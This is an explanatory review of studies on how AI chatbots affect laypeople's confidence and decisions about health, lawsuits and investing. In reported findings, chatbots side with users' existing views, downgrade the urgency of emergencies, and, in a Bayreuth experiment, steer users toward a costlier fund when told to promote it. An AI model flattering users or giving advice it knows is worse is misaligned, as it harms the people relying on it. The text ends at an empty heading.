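People sound much more cautious when researchers ask them about AI in general, though someone who distrusts chatbots can still find a particular answer convincing. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic rated their confidence in doctors' recommendations at a median of 5 and in language models' at 2. A review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, describes experiments in which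 people intended to follow a chatbot's advice less than a physician's, but this evidence is mostly about intentions rather than behavior.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a 500-person test of warnings about the risks of using AI for health information. The warnings reduced trust in the AI but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on it.

### When the AI agrees with a self-diagnosis

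*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI advice affects the diagnosis that many patients already have in mind. The 81 participants in Germany read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded "AI" recommendation, which agreed with them in half of the cases and disagreed in the other half, and answered again.

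Average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 when the AI agreed with people's diagnoses. When it disagreed, confidence barely changed, from 4.42 to 4.34, although people switched diagnosis 45.7% of the time. Using a warm, human-sounding voice rather than a flat, mechanical one made no difference.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the lopsided pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. Part of it needs no bias, however. Suppose someone thinks diagnosis A is 60% likely and B and C are 20% likely each, and expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two options. If the AI says A, the person's confidence in A should rise to

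(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 88%.

If the AI says B, then B becomes the best guess, with a probability of

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 54%.

Confidence in the preferred diagnosis rises by 28 points in one case and falls by 6 in the other, and the person reasons correctly in both. The experiment's results fit this pattern fairly well. People who switched were slightly surer of their new diagnosis than they had been of the old one (+0.24), and those who kept their original diagnosis became somewhat less sure (−0.36).

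The added confidence was unjustified because the researchers had arranged the agreement in advance, whatever the participant chose. Being told "yes" added about a point of confidence when it should have added none. The experiment didn't score answers as right or wrong, so it can't show how overconfident people became. Real chatbots don't agree at random, but they tend to side with the user, as Cheng and colleagues found with personal disputes. A patient who asks whether chest pain could be heartburn may get a similarly uninformative confirmation.

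### Skipping the doctor

Harm is most likely when a patient decides not to seek care. Fewer AI users report having done this on its advice than the one in three who, in the survey that Hansen cites, said they would. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults from late 2025, in which 14% of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days had not seen a provider they otherwise would have seen, because of what the AI told them. (West Health converts this to about 14 million people, but 14% of the 66 million health users it reports would be about 9 million.)

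Other surveys give higher figures. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a survey that recruited Polish adults through social media, 27.7% of those who used AI before consultations had at some point skipped a visit because the AI suggested they didn't need one. Of 880 people who used AI for health, 56 said they had stopped taking a medicine without first consulting a doctor. People who answer a social-media survey about AI probably use it more than most people do.

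AI also prompts some people to see a doctor. In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3% had postponed a visit because AI reassured them, but 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. Two-thirds of the Polish AI users to whom the question applied had asked for additional tests or a second opinion.

None of these surveys recorded whether the skipped visits were necessary, or showed that overconfidence was the cause. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit but only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, so at least seven in ten of those who skipped did not strongly trust it. Some may have found a plausible reason to avoid a bill, since 27% of recent users said they used AI because they didn't want to pay for a visit.

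The polls also show some signs of overconfidence. In the Gallup survey, 46% of AI health users said it had made them more confident about talking to a provider, which is useful if what they learned was right. KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount on health, compared with 18% of those who hadn't, though people who already trusted it would be more likely to try it. In a later KFF poll, most AI users said they could tell true health information from false, and few regularly checked it elsewhere. Their self-assessment is hard to accept given how the Oxford participants performed. But nobody tested the people KFF polled, and they might have said the same about Google.

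### People who would otherwise have no advice

The strongest defense of medical chatbots is that many users would not otherwise see a doctor. Among people earning under $24,000 a year who had recently used AI for health, 32% told Gallup they had done so because they could not pay for a visit. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. PBS quotes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment is worth taking time off for. If her alternative is to guess, even a mediocre chatbot could leave her better informed.

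The Oxford trial cannot refute this, because its control group had a search engine and a good public health website. The experiment by Kopka and colleagues comes closer, since participants made their first choice with no help, and ChatGPT did not improve their choices. But that experiment dates from March 2024, and the Oxford participants took part between 21 August and 14 October 2024. The models they used are now far behind the best ones, and search engines now show AI summaries to people like those in the Oxford control group.

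Newer systems can also ask for information that novices don't know to give. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google with 13,917 people who described real symptoms through the Fitbit app. Some talked to a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that let them lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and others talked to versions that interviewed them first. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average, measured by how often their five suggested diagnoses included the one a clinician later gave. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the AI.

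This does much to fix the incomplete descriptions seen in the Oxford study. It doesn't show that users would be better informed, because this study had no group without AI and compared the diagnoses on the AI's list, not the ones users believed. A patient given five possibilities still has to choose among them, which is the task the Oxford participants did worst.

A chatbot's most important task for someone without a doctor to turn to is recognizing an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, on 60 written cases. The service recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions but rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. These included a dangerous complication of diabetes and impending respiratory failure, for which it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In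 borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually toward less urgent care, when the description mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. A patient whose family thinks the symptoms are nothing could easily mistake a reply influenced by that view for an independent second opinion. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the error rate with real patients may differ.

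## Legal problems

When someone sues without a lawyer in a US federal court, a public database records the date, the type of case and how it ended. Researchers can use these records to see what people did as chatbots spread, without relying on people to remember and admit it, as surveys of patients do. The records do not show how sure anyone was of winning.

### More people suing without a lawyer

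Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding mass litigation and suits by prisoners. People representing themselves accounted for about 11% of cases for almost two decades, and then their share rose quickly.

| | Share of cases without a lawyer | Number of such cases | Sampled complaints with AI-written text |
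|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 | about 11% | 23,210 a year | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 27,370 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 31,478 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 41,490 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

The growth came from plaintiffs. The number representing themselves roughly doubled, from 19,705 per year before ChatGPT to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell. The growth was concentrated in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, with little increase in patent or product liability cases. The number of cases with lawyers held steady, which suggests that many of the new self-represented plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued. Some may instead have stopped using lawyers, and the lawyers may have replaced them with new clients.

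The last column comes from a commercial AI-text detector, Pangram, which Shah and Levy ran on 200 randomly chosen complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from each year. Because the sample is small, the true share for early 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%. It also includes complaints written by lawyers and underrepresents people without lawyers, so 18% is not an estimate of how many novices use AI. AI writing may be more common in state courts, which handle most US lawsuits. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study that found signs of AI writing in over a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

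### Georgetown's objections

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the rise in filings without lawyers, which Shah and Levy blame on AI, may have other causes. These filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as household debt and missed payments grew. People who can't pay their credit card bills can't afford a lawyer. The growth occurred in "simple" cases, which tend to involve poorer people, while patent holders can afford lawyers. The biggest jump came in 2025, when the federal government was withdrawing from consumer and civil rights enforcement and leaving people to bring their own cases.

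Shah and Levy acknowledge much of this. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group of courts without them, and Shah and Levy state that they do not identify a causal effect. But the alternative explanations also have gaps. Debt mostly turns people into defendants, and fewer defendants represented themselves, though hardship could still produce plaintiffs, such as people fighting a foreclosure. The retreat from enforcement may help explain the rise in 2025, but the share had already risen by three percentage points in 2024, under the previous administration.

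The two sides also disagree about the years around the Great Recession. Shah and Levy describe the share as stable throughout, while Georgetown Law finds a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012 in the same data. If Georgetown Law is right, economic hardship alone has raised the share by most of the amount now in dispute.

Georgetown also criticizes the detector, Pangram. Such tools wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than native speakers, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal text. False positives seem to be rare in legal complaints, though, since Pangram flagged only one of the 800 from before 2023. Pangram may also miss AI-written complaints, which is harder to rule out. In one study that Georgetown cites, paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%, so the true share of AI-written complaints could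 be higher than the table shows.

### Cheaper lawsuits or false hope

Suppose that chatbots did cause most of the surge. Overconfidence is only one of the ways they could have done it. Put simply, a person sues when

q × V > c,

where q is the chance of winning they believe they have, V is what they would win, and c is the cost in money and effort. Take an invented claim worth $5,000 that its owner gives a 10% chance, so that suing is worth $500. The federal filing fee is $405. If the paperwork takes 40 hours, and the person values an hour at $20, the total cost is $1,205 and they stay home. A chatbot that cuts the work to three hours brings the cost down to $465, and now they sue, with exactly the same belief about their chances. A chatbot that saved no work but persuaded them that their chance was 25% would also lead them to sue, because the claim would seem worth $1,250.

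Only the second person has become overconfident, but the court records would look the same for both. An increase in weak cases wouldn't prove overconfidence either, because cheaper paperwork brings in weaker cases even if everyone judges their chances perfectly. When suing costs $1,205, it makes sense only for people who put their chances of winning above 24%. At $465, it makes sense for anyone above 9%.

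The cases of people without lawyers do not seem to have become much weaker. These litigants have long done worse than people with lawyers, even in the same kind of case and the same court. Shah and Levy found that among their cases that ended within 180 days, clear wins stayed below 1%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and dismissals by a judge rose from 60% to 63%. Georgetown Law cites the changes in losses and settlements as signs of improvement but leaves out the dismissals. The share of cases ending in a loss or dismissal fell from 79% to 76%.

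In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints by people without lawyers, using sentence lengths, variety of vocabulary and words that chatbots favor. Complaints that scored high on these signs looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the rest. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and more of them ended before the defendant had answered.

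Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations. Chatbots may supply citations but not the facts that federal judges look for to make a claim plausible. Cheaper drafting may bring in weaker claims. Or a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a weak claim feel strong. The third would be overconfidence, but Cohen-Sasson says the study cannot separate it from the other two. There are also simpler possibilities. The high-scoring group contained a larger share of first-time plaintiffs (79.4%, against 70.2%), who may make more mistakes with or without a chatbot. The score is also rough. Some complaints from before ChatGPT passed the threshold, so the group includes people who write that way without a chatbot.

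Litigants vary widely in how well they judge their own competence. In Vermont, lawsuits by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024, nearly all of them asking a judge to make the immigration service decide a delayed application. Shah and Levy trace the increase to online guides, and quote one whose writer drafted the papers with Microsoft Copilot. "I knew just AI wasn't enough, and I know nothing about law," the writer explained, and recommended a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr who would check the draft for $150. This novice had a fairly accurate idea of their own competence and used AI to file a lawsuit that Shah and Levy consider legitimate.

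The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a man at the other extreme. Three months after a court dismissed his case, he returned with a new complaint written with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 further filings. The judge dismissed the case again and ordered that anything else he sent be shredded. The man, who was living in his car, said he would soon use AI to produce "SCOTUS-grade" filings, meaning fit for the Supreme Court. Reporters pick striking cases, and even this man seems to trust the software at least as much as himself.

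### Advice from a chatbot and advice from a lawyer

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) directly measured laypeople's confidence in legal advice. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones on a Reddit forum. GPT-4o answered all 18, and three British lawyers each answered the questions in their own specialty. Participants in the UK read one answer to each question, with half the answers coming from GPT-4o, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they "would feel confident acting on the advice provided".

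| | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, author hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, author named (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, author hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People were slightly more willing to act on the chatbot's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know who had written it, but there was no detectable difference when they did. In a third experiment, another 110 people judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's answer as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

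People rated GPT-4o's advice a quarter to half a point higher than the lawyers' on a nine-point scale, a small gap that the press could easily exaggerate into a finding that people trust chatbots more than lawyers. More notably, they felt confident about nearly all the advice, whoever wrote it. Nobody checked whether the advice was right, so the ratings can't show overconfidence, and Schneiders and colleagues say that checking it should come next. The lawyers were also working in an unfamiliar format, since they seldom answer a client in one paragraph. GPT-4o's answers were shorter but harder to read, and people may have mistaken difficult language for expertise.

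In one of the questions, someone's father had received a ticket for breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law" after getting stuck on a speed bump. GPT-4o repeated the name of this law and said that it forbids obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaching traffic orders for particular roads, and stated the maximum fine. Both answers read smoothly, and a layperson who doesn't know the 1984 Act has little reason to prefer the lawyer's.

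*Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) gives similar examples from a lawyer's practice. A client facing a charge in Kansas may arrive with a promising Tennessee ruling from a chatbot. The client can find the ruling on the court's website and feel reassured, but it takes a closer reading to see whether it says what the chatbot claimed or applies in Kansas. Davies also cites research in which three AI tools made for lawyers gave wrong or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time.

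Users cause some of the trouble by leaving out relevant details, as they did in the Oxford medical trial. In a small pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in China, 16 students read about a real case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that mattered to the dispute, and the other students included 68.1%, though their messages were of similar length. A chatbot can answer an incomplete question correctly and still leave the user with a wrong idea of their own case.

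### What people ask

In Britain, the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab collected real conversations with chatbots. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports on a survey of 3,287 adults around the start of 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (about one in six) had used a chatbot for help with it, and 77 of those shared their chats.

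In many of the chats, users do not seem to think they know the law well. Users asked for explanations without jargon, and one pasted in an email from their own solicitor and wanted it in "normal person language". Others wanted a complaint polished, or a script for a phone call with a bailiff. Some were frightened of going to court or worried about losing their job. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes one user who felt "a little lost and powerless".

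A few chats come closer to the pattern that worries critics. Some people used the chatbot to check up on their lawyers, which can be sensible. One was unimpressed to learn that their solicitor had verified a building's height on Google Maps. Another person described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view of it. An agreeable chatbot is likely to say yes to such a question, and JUSTICE suspects that people who seek comfort and legal advice at the same time may get worse advice.

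Only 6% of users relied on the chatbot alone, and the average user consulted 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for everyone else in a dispute. Chatbot users were less likely to have seen a solicitor (33.9%, against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to a legal helpline or the free advice charity Citizens Advice. This fits careful people who check what they read at least as well as it fits overconfident ones. Users may also have consulted more sources because their problems were harder. The survey didn't assess the chatbots' answers or follow what people did with them, and those who shared their chats chose which ones to show.

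### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to measure how strong laypeople think their legal case is, or how much law they think they know, before and after they use a chatbot. So premise 2, that confidence rises more than results do, and premise 3, that people become surer of their own knowledge, remain untested in law.

The closest evidence comes from outside law. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people became more confident that they were right in a personal quarrel when a chatbot sided with them than when it criticized them. This is relevant to law because lawsuits often start as quarrels. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used a before-and-after design, which the legal studies lack. People answered questions, then answered again after seeing a language model's answer and how confident it was. Their accuracy rose from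 62.4% to 69.9%, but their confidence rose from 68.5% to 84.5%, so their overconfidence more than doubled, from about 6 percentage points to 15.

A legal version would not be hard to build. Researchers could take disputes that courts have already decided, ask people playing the plaintiff to estimate their chance of winning, let them use a chatbot or a search engine, and ask again. With enough cases, they could compare the estimates with how often such plaintiffs won. It would help to include some cases where the right answer is that nothing can be done, as Dela Torre's lawyer told her.

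### Chatbots and the rules on practicing law

Her case is now the main test of who is responsible for such advice. *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026) reports that the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, accusing it of interfering with the settlement and practicing law without a license. One of Dela Torre's filings cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal ruling on employee benefits, but the real case of that name is a 2011 Illinois Supreme Court decision on consumer protection. Dela Torre has objected to the suit against OpenAI, calling ChatGPT "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like me".

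The case was still pending in October 2026. Kalish points out that OpenAI praises ChatGPT in its court papers for widening access to justice, but also argues that software that predicts text can't have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Nippon replies that the company is responsible for its product regardless of what the product knows. A 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services and looks like the obvious one to use, but Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals.

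Since October 2025, OpenAI's terms have prohibited using ChatGPT for legal advice, which may protect the company in later cases, whether or not users read the terms. Advocates for people without lawyers disagree about what should happen next. David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Bayles that policymakers should compare an imperfect tool with the alternative for people who can't afford a lawyer. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts said that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice".

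Judges are also deciding whether the other side may read what people type into a chatbot. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude was not his lawyer. But magistrate judges in Michigan and Colorado protected the chatbot records of people representing themselves.

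## Money and investing

Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 people who invest their own money and found that nearly half used generative AI to help, mostly to gather and interpret financial data. Researchers in finance have also given people a chatbot and measured how it changed their opinion of their own ability, the kind of experiment that is missing in law.

In investing, it is easy to mix up people's confidence, the quality of their decisions, and how much money they make or lose. A novice who puts their savings into one company on a hunch has made a poor decision even if the share price doubles. Most studies measure only one of the three.

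### Chatting about an earnings report

*Interactivity and Illusions of Ability* (Croom, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, tested whether interacting with a chatbot makes investors think more highly of their own abilities. In the first experiment, 264 accounting students read the earnings reports of two invented sportswear companies and answered five questions about each, such as how its sales channels were trending. One group typed questions to FinGPT, a tool Croom had built on GPT-3.5, and watched the answers appear word by word. A second group saw the same answers already printed on the page. A third group had no AI but could search the report for keywords.

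Croom restricted the chatbot to the information in the printed version, so both AI groups could learn the same things. The students then rated how well they could answer questions about another company's annual report without help and took a quiz on the two companies.

| | Self-rated ability without help (1 to 11) | Quiz score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.11 | 4.62 |
| AI answers printed on the page | 6.22 | 6.65 |
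| Chat with the AI | 6.69 | 6.05 |

Students who read the printed answers learned the most but rated themselves about the same as students without AI. Students who chatted learned less than the readers but rated themselves about half a point higher than either group. The conversation seems to have raised their self-ratings, since the same help in print did not. In Aslanov and Felmer's experiment on explanations, students who questioned a chatbot likewise overrated their understanding more than students who read the identical text.

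Croom's explanation is that chatting makes people feel in control, which makes it harder for them to separate their own work from the tool's. On another scale from 1 to 11, students who chatted rated their control over FinGPT's answers at 6.8, compared with 4.8 for readers.

This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, that the extra confidence is in people's own knowledge, but the effect is not very certain and is small, with a gap between chatters and readers of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Croom used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance, and a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Croom also dropped 18 students who did not use FinGPT. The test statistics imply that 76 chatters and 103 readers remained, so most of the dropped students probably came from the chat group, which makes the groups less comparable.

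Nobody tested the students on a new company without help, so it isn't clear which group rated itself accurately. Croom assigned the groups at random, so they were presumably equally able. If chatting taught students nothing about reading reports, at least one group misjudged its ability, possibly the readers, by rating themselves too low.

In a second experiment, all 120 students could type questions, but half used a clumsier tool that took 30 seconds to answer, added irrelevant information and showed one reply at a time. Students with the smoother version again rated themselves about half a point higher (6.66 against 6.13).

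### From self-confidence to buying shares

Croom's third experiment tested whether higher self-ratings make people more willing to invest. The 389 participants were adults with stock market experience, so they were not strictly novices. They studied one company, FitWear, using either the chat or the printed answers. Half got questions that required interpretation, such as what regional sales indicated, and the other half only had to look up figures.

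On the harder questions, chatters rated their ability to evaluate FitWear as an investment at 8.48 out of 11, compared with 7.89 for readers. On the easier ones, there was no detectable difference. Croom had predicted this, because people who couldn't have done the task without the tool can mistake more of its ability for their own. Chatters' ratings of their general ability to read financial reports rose by about half a point on the harder questions and fell by about half a point on the easier ones. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, so both could be due to chance.

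Croom writes in the dissertation's abstract that interacting with AI increases willingness to invest, but the evidence is indirect. Croom predicted that chatting would increase willingness more on the harder questions, where it had raised self-ratings. Instead, the increase was about the same on the easier ones. Something other than self-confidence must therefore have increased willingness, at least on the easier questions.

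Croom then used a statistical model to estimate how much of the effect on willingness was due to changes in self-ratings. On the harder questions the estimate was positive, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. But participants rated their ability after saying how willing they were to invest, and someone who has just said they would buy a stock may feel obliged to say they know how to judge it. Participants also had no money at stake, and the FitWear question had no right answer, so the experiment could not measure the quality of their decisions.

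### Entering the stock market

In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a search engine, which Croom did not. They randomly gave 374 people a chatbot, a keyword search engine or no source of information, and asked them to make investment decisions with real payoffs. According to LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, people first chose between an ordinary stock fund, a similar fund that invests by environmental and social criteria, and risk-free cash, knowing only the names of the options. They could then revise their choice using the tool they had been given. The chatbot was an unlabeled version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

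People with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market, and to stay in it, than people with a search engine or no tool. The results also suggest that the chatbot made investing seem easier and people more confident in their choices. This supports the first premise, that AI raises confidence. It doesn't settle the second, that confidence rises more than results do, because the right choice between cash and shares depends on a person's circumstances.

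Greater participation in the stock market may well be a gain. Someone who saves $1,200 a year for 30 years would end up with about $41,700 in a savings account paying 1%, and about $79,700 in a stock fund returning 5%. Even an expensive fund that returned only 4% after fees would leave them with about $67,300. These returns are invented, and stock markets can fall for years, so the example doesn't justify investing money that will be needed soon. But an overconfident novice who bought the expensive fund would still probably end up much better off than a less confident one who stayed out of the market.

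Damm and colleagues also planted beliefs in some participants' minds and found that access to the chatbot let people confirm and strengthen them. This could happen even with an unbiased chatbot, because users could phrase their questions so that its answers supported what they wanted to believe. So a tool that could help a timid saver buy a diversified fund could also help an excited one justify a bad idea.

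### Correcting mistaken beliefs

A chatbot can also correct common financial misconceptions. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, ran three preregistered studies in which participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants then discussed the misconception they held most strongly with a chatbot told to correct it. They also discussed the neutral statement they agreed with most strongly, which had no right answer. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the neutral statement, so the conversation did not simply make people less sure of everything. The difference was about 18 points after the researchers adjusted for how strongly people had held each belief beforehand. The change was still present ten days later.

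On average, people moved toward the middle of the scale, which meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the misconception, but they did not come to reject it. For a novice this may be a good outcome, since it is close to admitting that one doesn't know.

The second study tested whether the instruction to correct people was necessary.

| | Change in belief, compared with an unrelated task | Share of people who became more convinced |
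|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | no detectable change | about 20% |
| Chatbot told only to discuss the belief | no detectable change | 27.6% |
| Chatbot told to correct the belief | 49 points lower | about the same as for the unrelated task |

The chatbot that only discussed the misconception did no better on average than having people reflect on their own, and more people became more convinced of the misconception with the chatbot than with reflection. Ross and colleagues counted anyone who moved at least five points further toward the misconception on a 200-point scale. That is a small shift, but other cutoffs gave similar results.

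One reason is that the model's answers were inconsistent. Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times how much it agreed with each of 20 financial statements, half of them misconceptions. Its answers to some misconceptions ranged from agreement to disagreement, and on average it agreed with several. A user could therefore get support for a mistaken belief by chance, even without chatbots' tendency to flatter. Ross and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot makes a belief seem reasonable by discussing it without challenging it.

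Ordinary chatbot users are more like the people in the "discuss" condition than those who got the corrective version, because most people don't think their beliefs are wrong and so don't ask a chatbot to correct them. However, newer models may give steadier answers than GPT-4o.

The corrective chatbot persuaded novices easily, which helps them when it is right but could mislead them when it is wrong. In the first study, people with less financial knowledge changed their minds more and found the chatbot more credible. In the third, explanations pitched well below a person's level corrected beliefs by about 29 points less than explanations at their level. That result applies to more knowledgeable people, because the least knowledgeable can't get an explanation pitched well below their level. These studies measured only beliefs, so they can't show whether anyone invested more wisely.

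### Recognizing poor advice

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) found that people had trouble telling a good adviser from a bad one. Sixty people each played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. An AI adviser running on a small open-weight model (Llama 3.1 8B) interviewed them about their preferences and then discussed four stocks with them. They ranked the stocks, and the researchers measured the correlation between their ranking and a financial expert's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

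People's stock rankings had a correlation of 0.11 with the expert's when the adviser ignored their preferences, and 0.31 when it used what it had learned in the interview. With the second adviser, the correlation was 0.48 if the interview had captured most of the investor's preferences and −0.23 if it had not, meaning that people in the latter group tended to prefer the less suitable stocks. Yet people rated the two advisers about the same on six of seven questions, including trust and satisfaction. They rated the adviser that used their preferences higher only on whether it provided the financial knowledge they needed.

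Takayanagi and colleagues also compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. People were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 against 4.88 out of 7), but their rankings matched the expert's less closely after talking to it (0.12 against 0.26). The comparison included about 30 people, so the difference in rankings could be due to chance.

Some interviews went badly because participants confused growth stocks, which investors expect to expand quickly, with value stocks, which look underpriced. Similarly, people in the Oxford medical trial left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered. The participants' confusion also means that the 0.48 and −0.23 don't measure only the adviser, since people who got their own preferences wrong may have ranked stocks badly whatever help they had. The participants were playing a role and had no money to lose, which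 may have made them less critical than real investors.

### A chatbot that works for the bank

In a larger experiment at the University of Bayreuth, participants did have money at stake. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people decide how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund, and then choose between two providers. Both funds tracked the same index but charged different fees. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B took 6 units and 3%. The final value is proportional to

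(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee).

For someone investing 50 units, A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7, so A is better. For someone investing 100, A gives 89.2 and B gives 91.2, so B is better. The index multiplies both figures equally, so the better provider stays better whether the market rises or falls. The choice of provider therefore measures decision quality independently of luck and a person's appetite for risk.

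The researchers randomly told each adviser which provider to promote. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better one.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (GPT-5 mini) | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Same chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
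| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The model could identify the better provider, choosing correctly 99% of the time when the researchers asked it a neutral question. Its bad advice came from its instructions, and most people followed that advice. Averaged over the two instructions, people with the ordinary chatbot chose correctly about 61% of the time, roughly as often as people without advice.

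People who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice. Knowing this did not make them detectably more careful. But they did not know which choice would earn the bonus, so they had no obvious way to correct for the bias except to ignore the advice and work out the best choice themselves.

Being good at the task did not protect people either. Among those who invested at least 67 units, for whom B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the ordinary chatbot promoted A. Greubel and colleagues suspect that some of these people simply looked for the lower management fee, which happened to give the right answer. Someone who relied on the fee alone would have been poorly equipped to judge a fluent argument for A.

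People seem to have barely noticed that the advice was bad. Those whose chatbot promoted the worse provider rated their satisfaction with it 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for the others.

The 30-point fall in the share of good choices is a large effect on behavior, but the financial loss was small. Choosing the wrong provider cost someone investing 50 or 100 units only about 2% of the fund's final value. Greubel and colleagues point out, however, that small differences in annual fees add up to substantial sums over 30 years of saving.

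### What happens to people's money

Outside the laboratory, evidence about profits comes mostly from markets, so it is hard to tell who gained. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.7 million questions about stocks that people asked a large Chinese AI platform in the first half of 2024. Greater use of AI was associated with more informed trading, meaning trades that better anticipate price movements. Users also tended to give positive feedback and keep asking questions when the answers contained more accurate trading signals, unlike Takayanagi's participants, who hardly distinguished good advisers from bad. This may be because users can soon see from stock prices whether a tip was right, while the laboratory participants never found out.

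People used AI differently depending on their financial sophistication, so these results don't show that novices made money. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, found that where people post matters too. On one investing forum, AI-assisted posts tended to be analytical, and their tone predicted later returns. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets, AI-assisted posts were more emotional and were followed by heavier trading, larger price swings and more lottery-like returns. People were already buying heavily before AI use rose there, so AI may have amplified the excitement rather than started it.

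A novice who asks a chatbot which stocks to buy also depends on the quality of its picks. Crisostomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity and found reasoning errors in their predictions. The predictions improved when a person guided and supervised the models, but novices are the least able to provide that supervision.

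### Overconfidence and fraud

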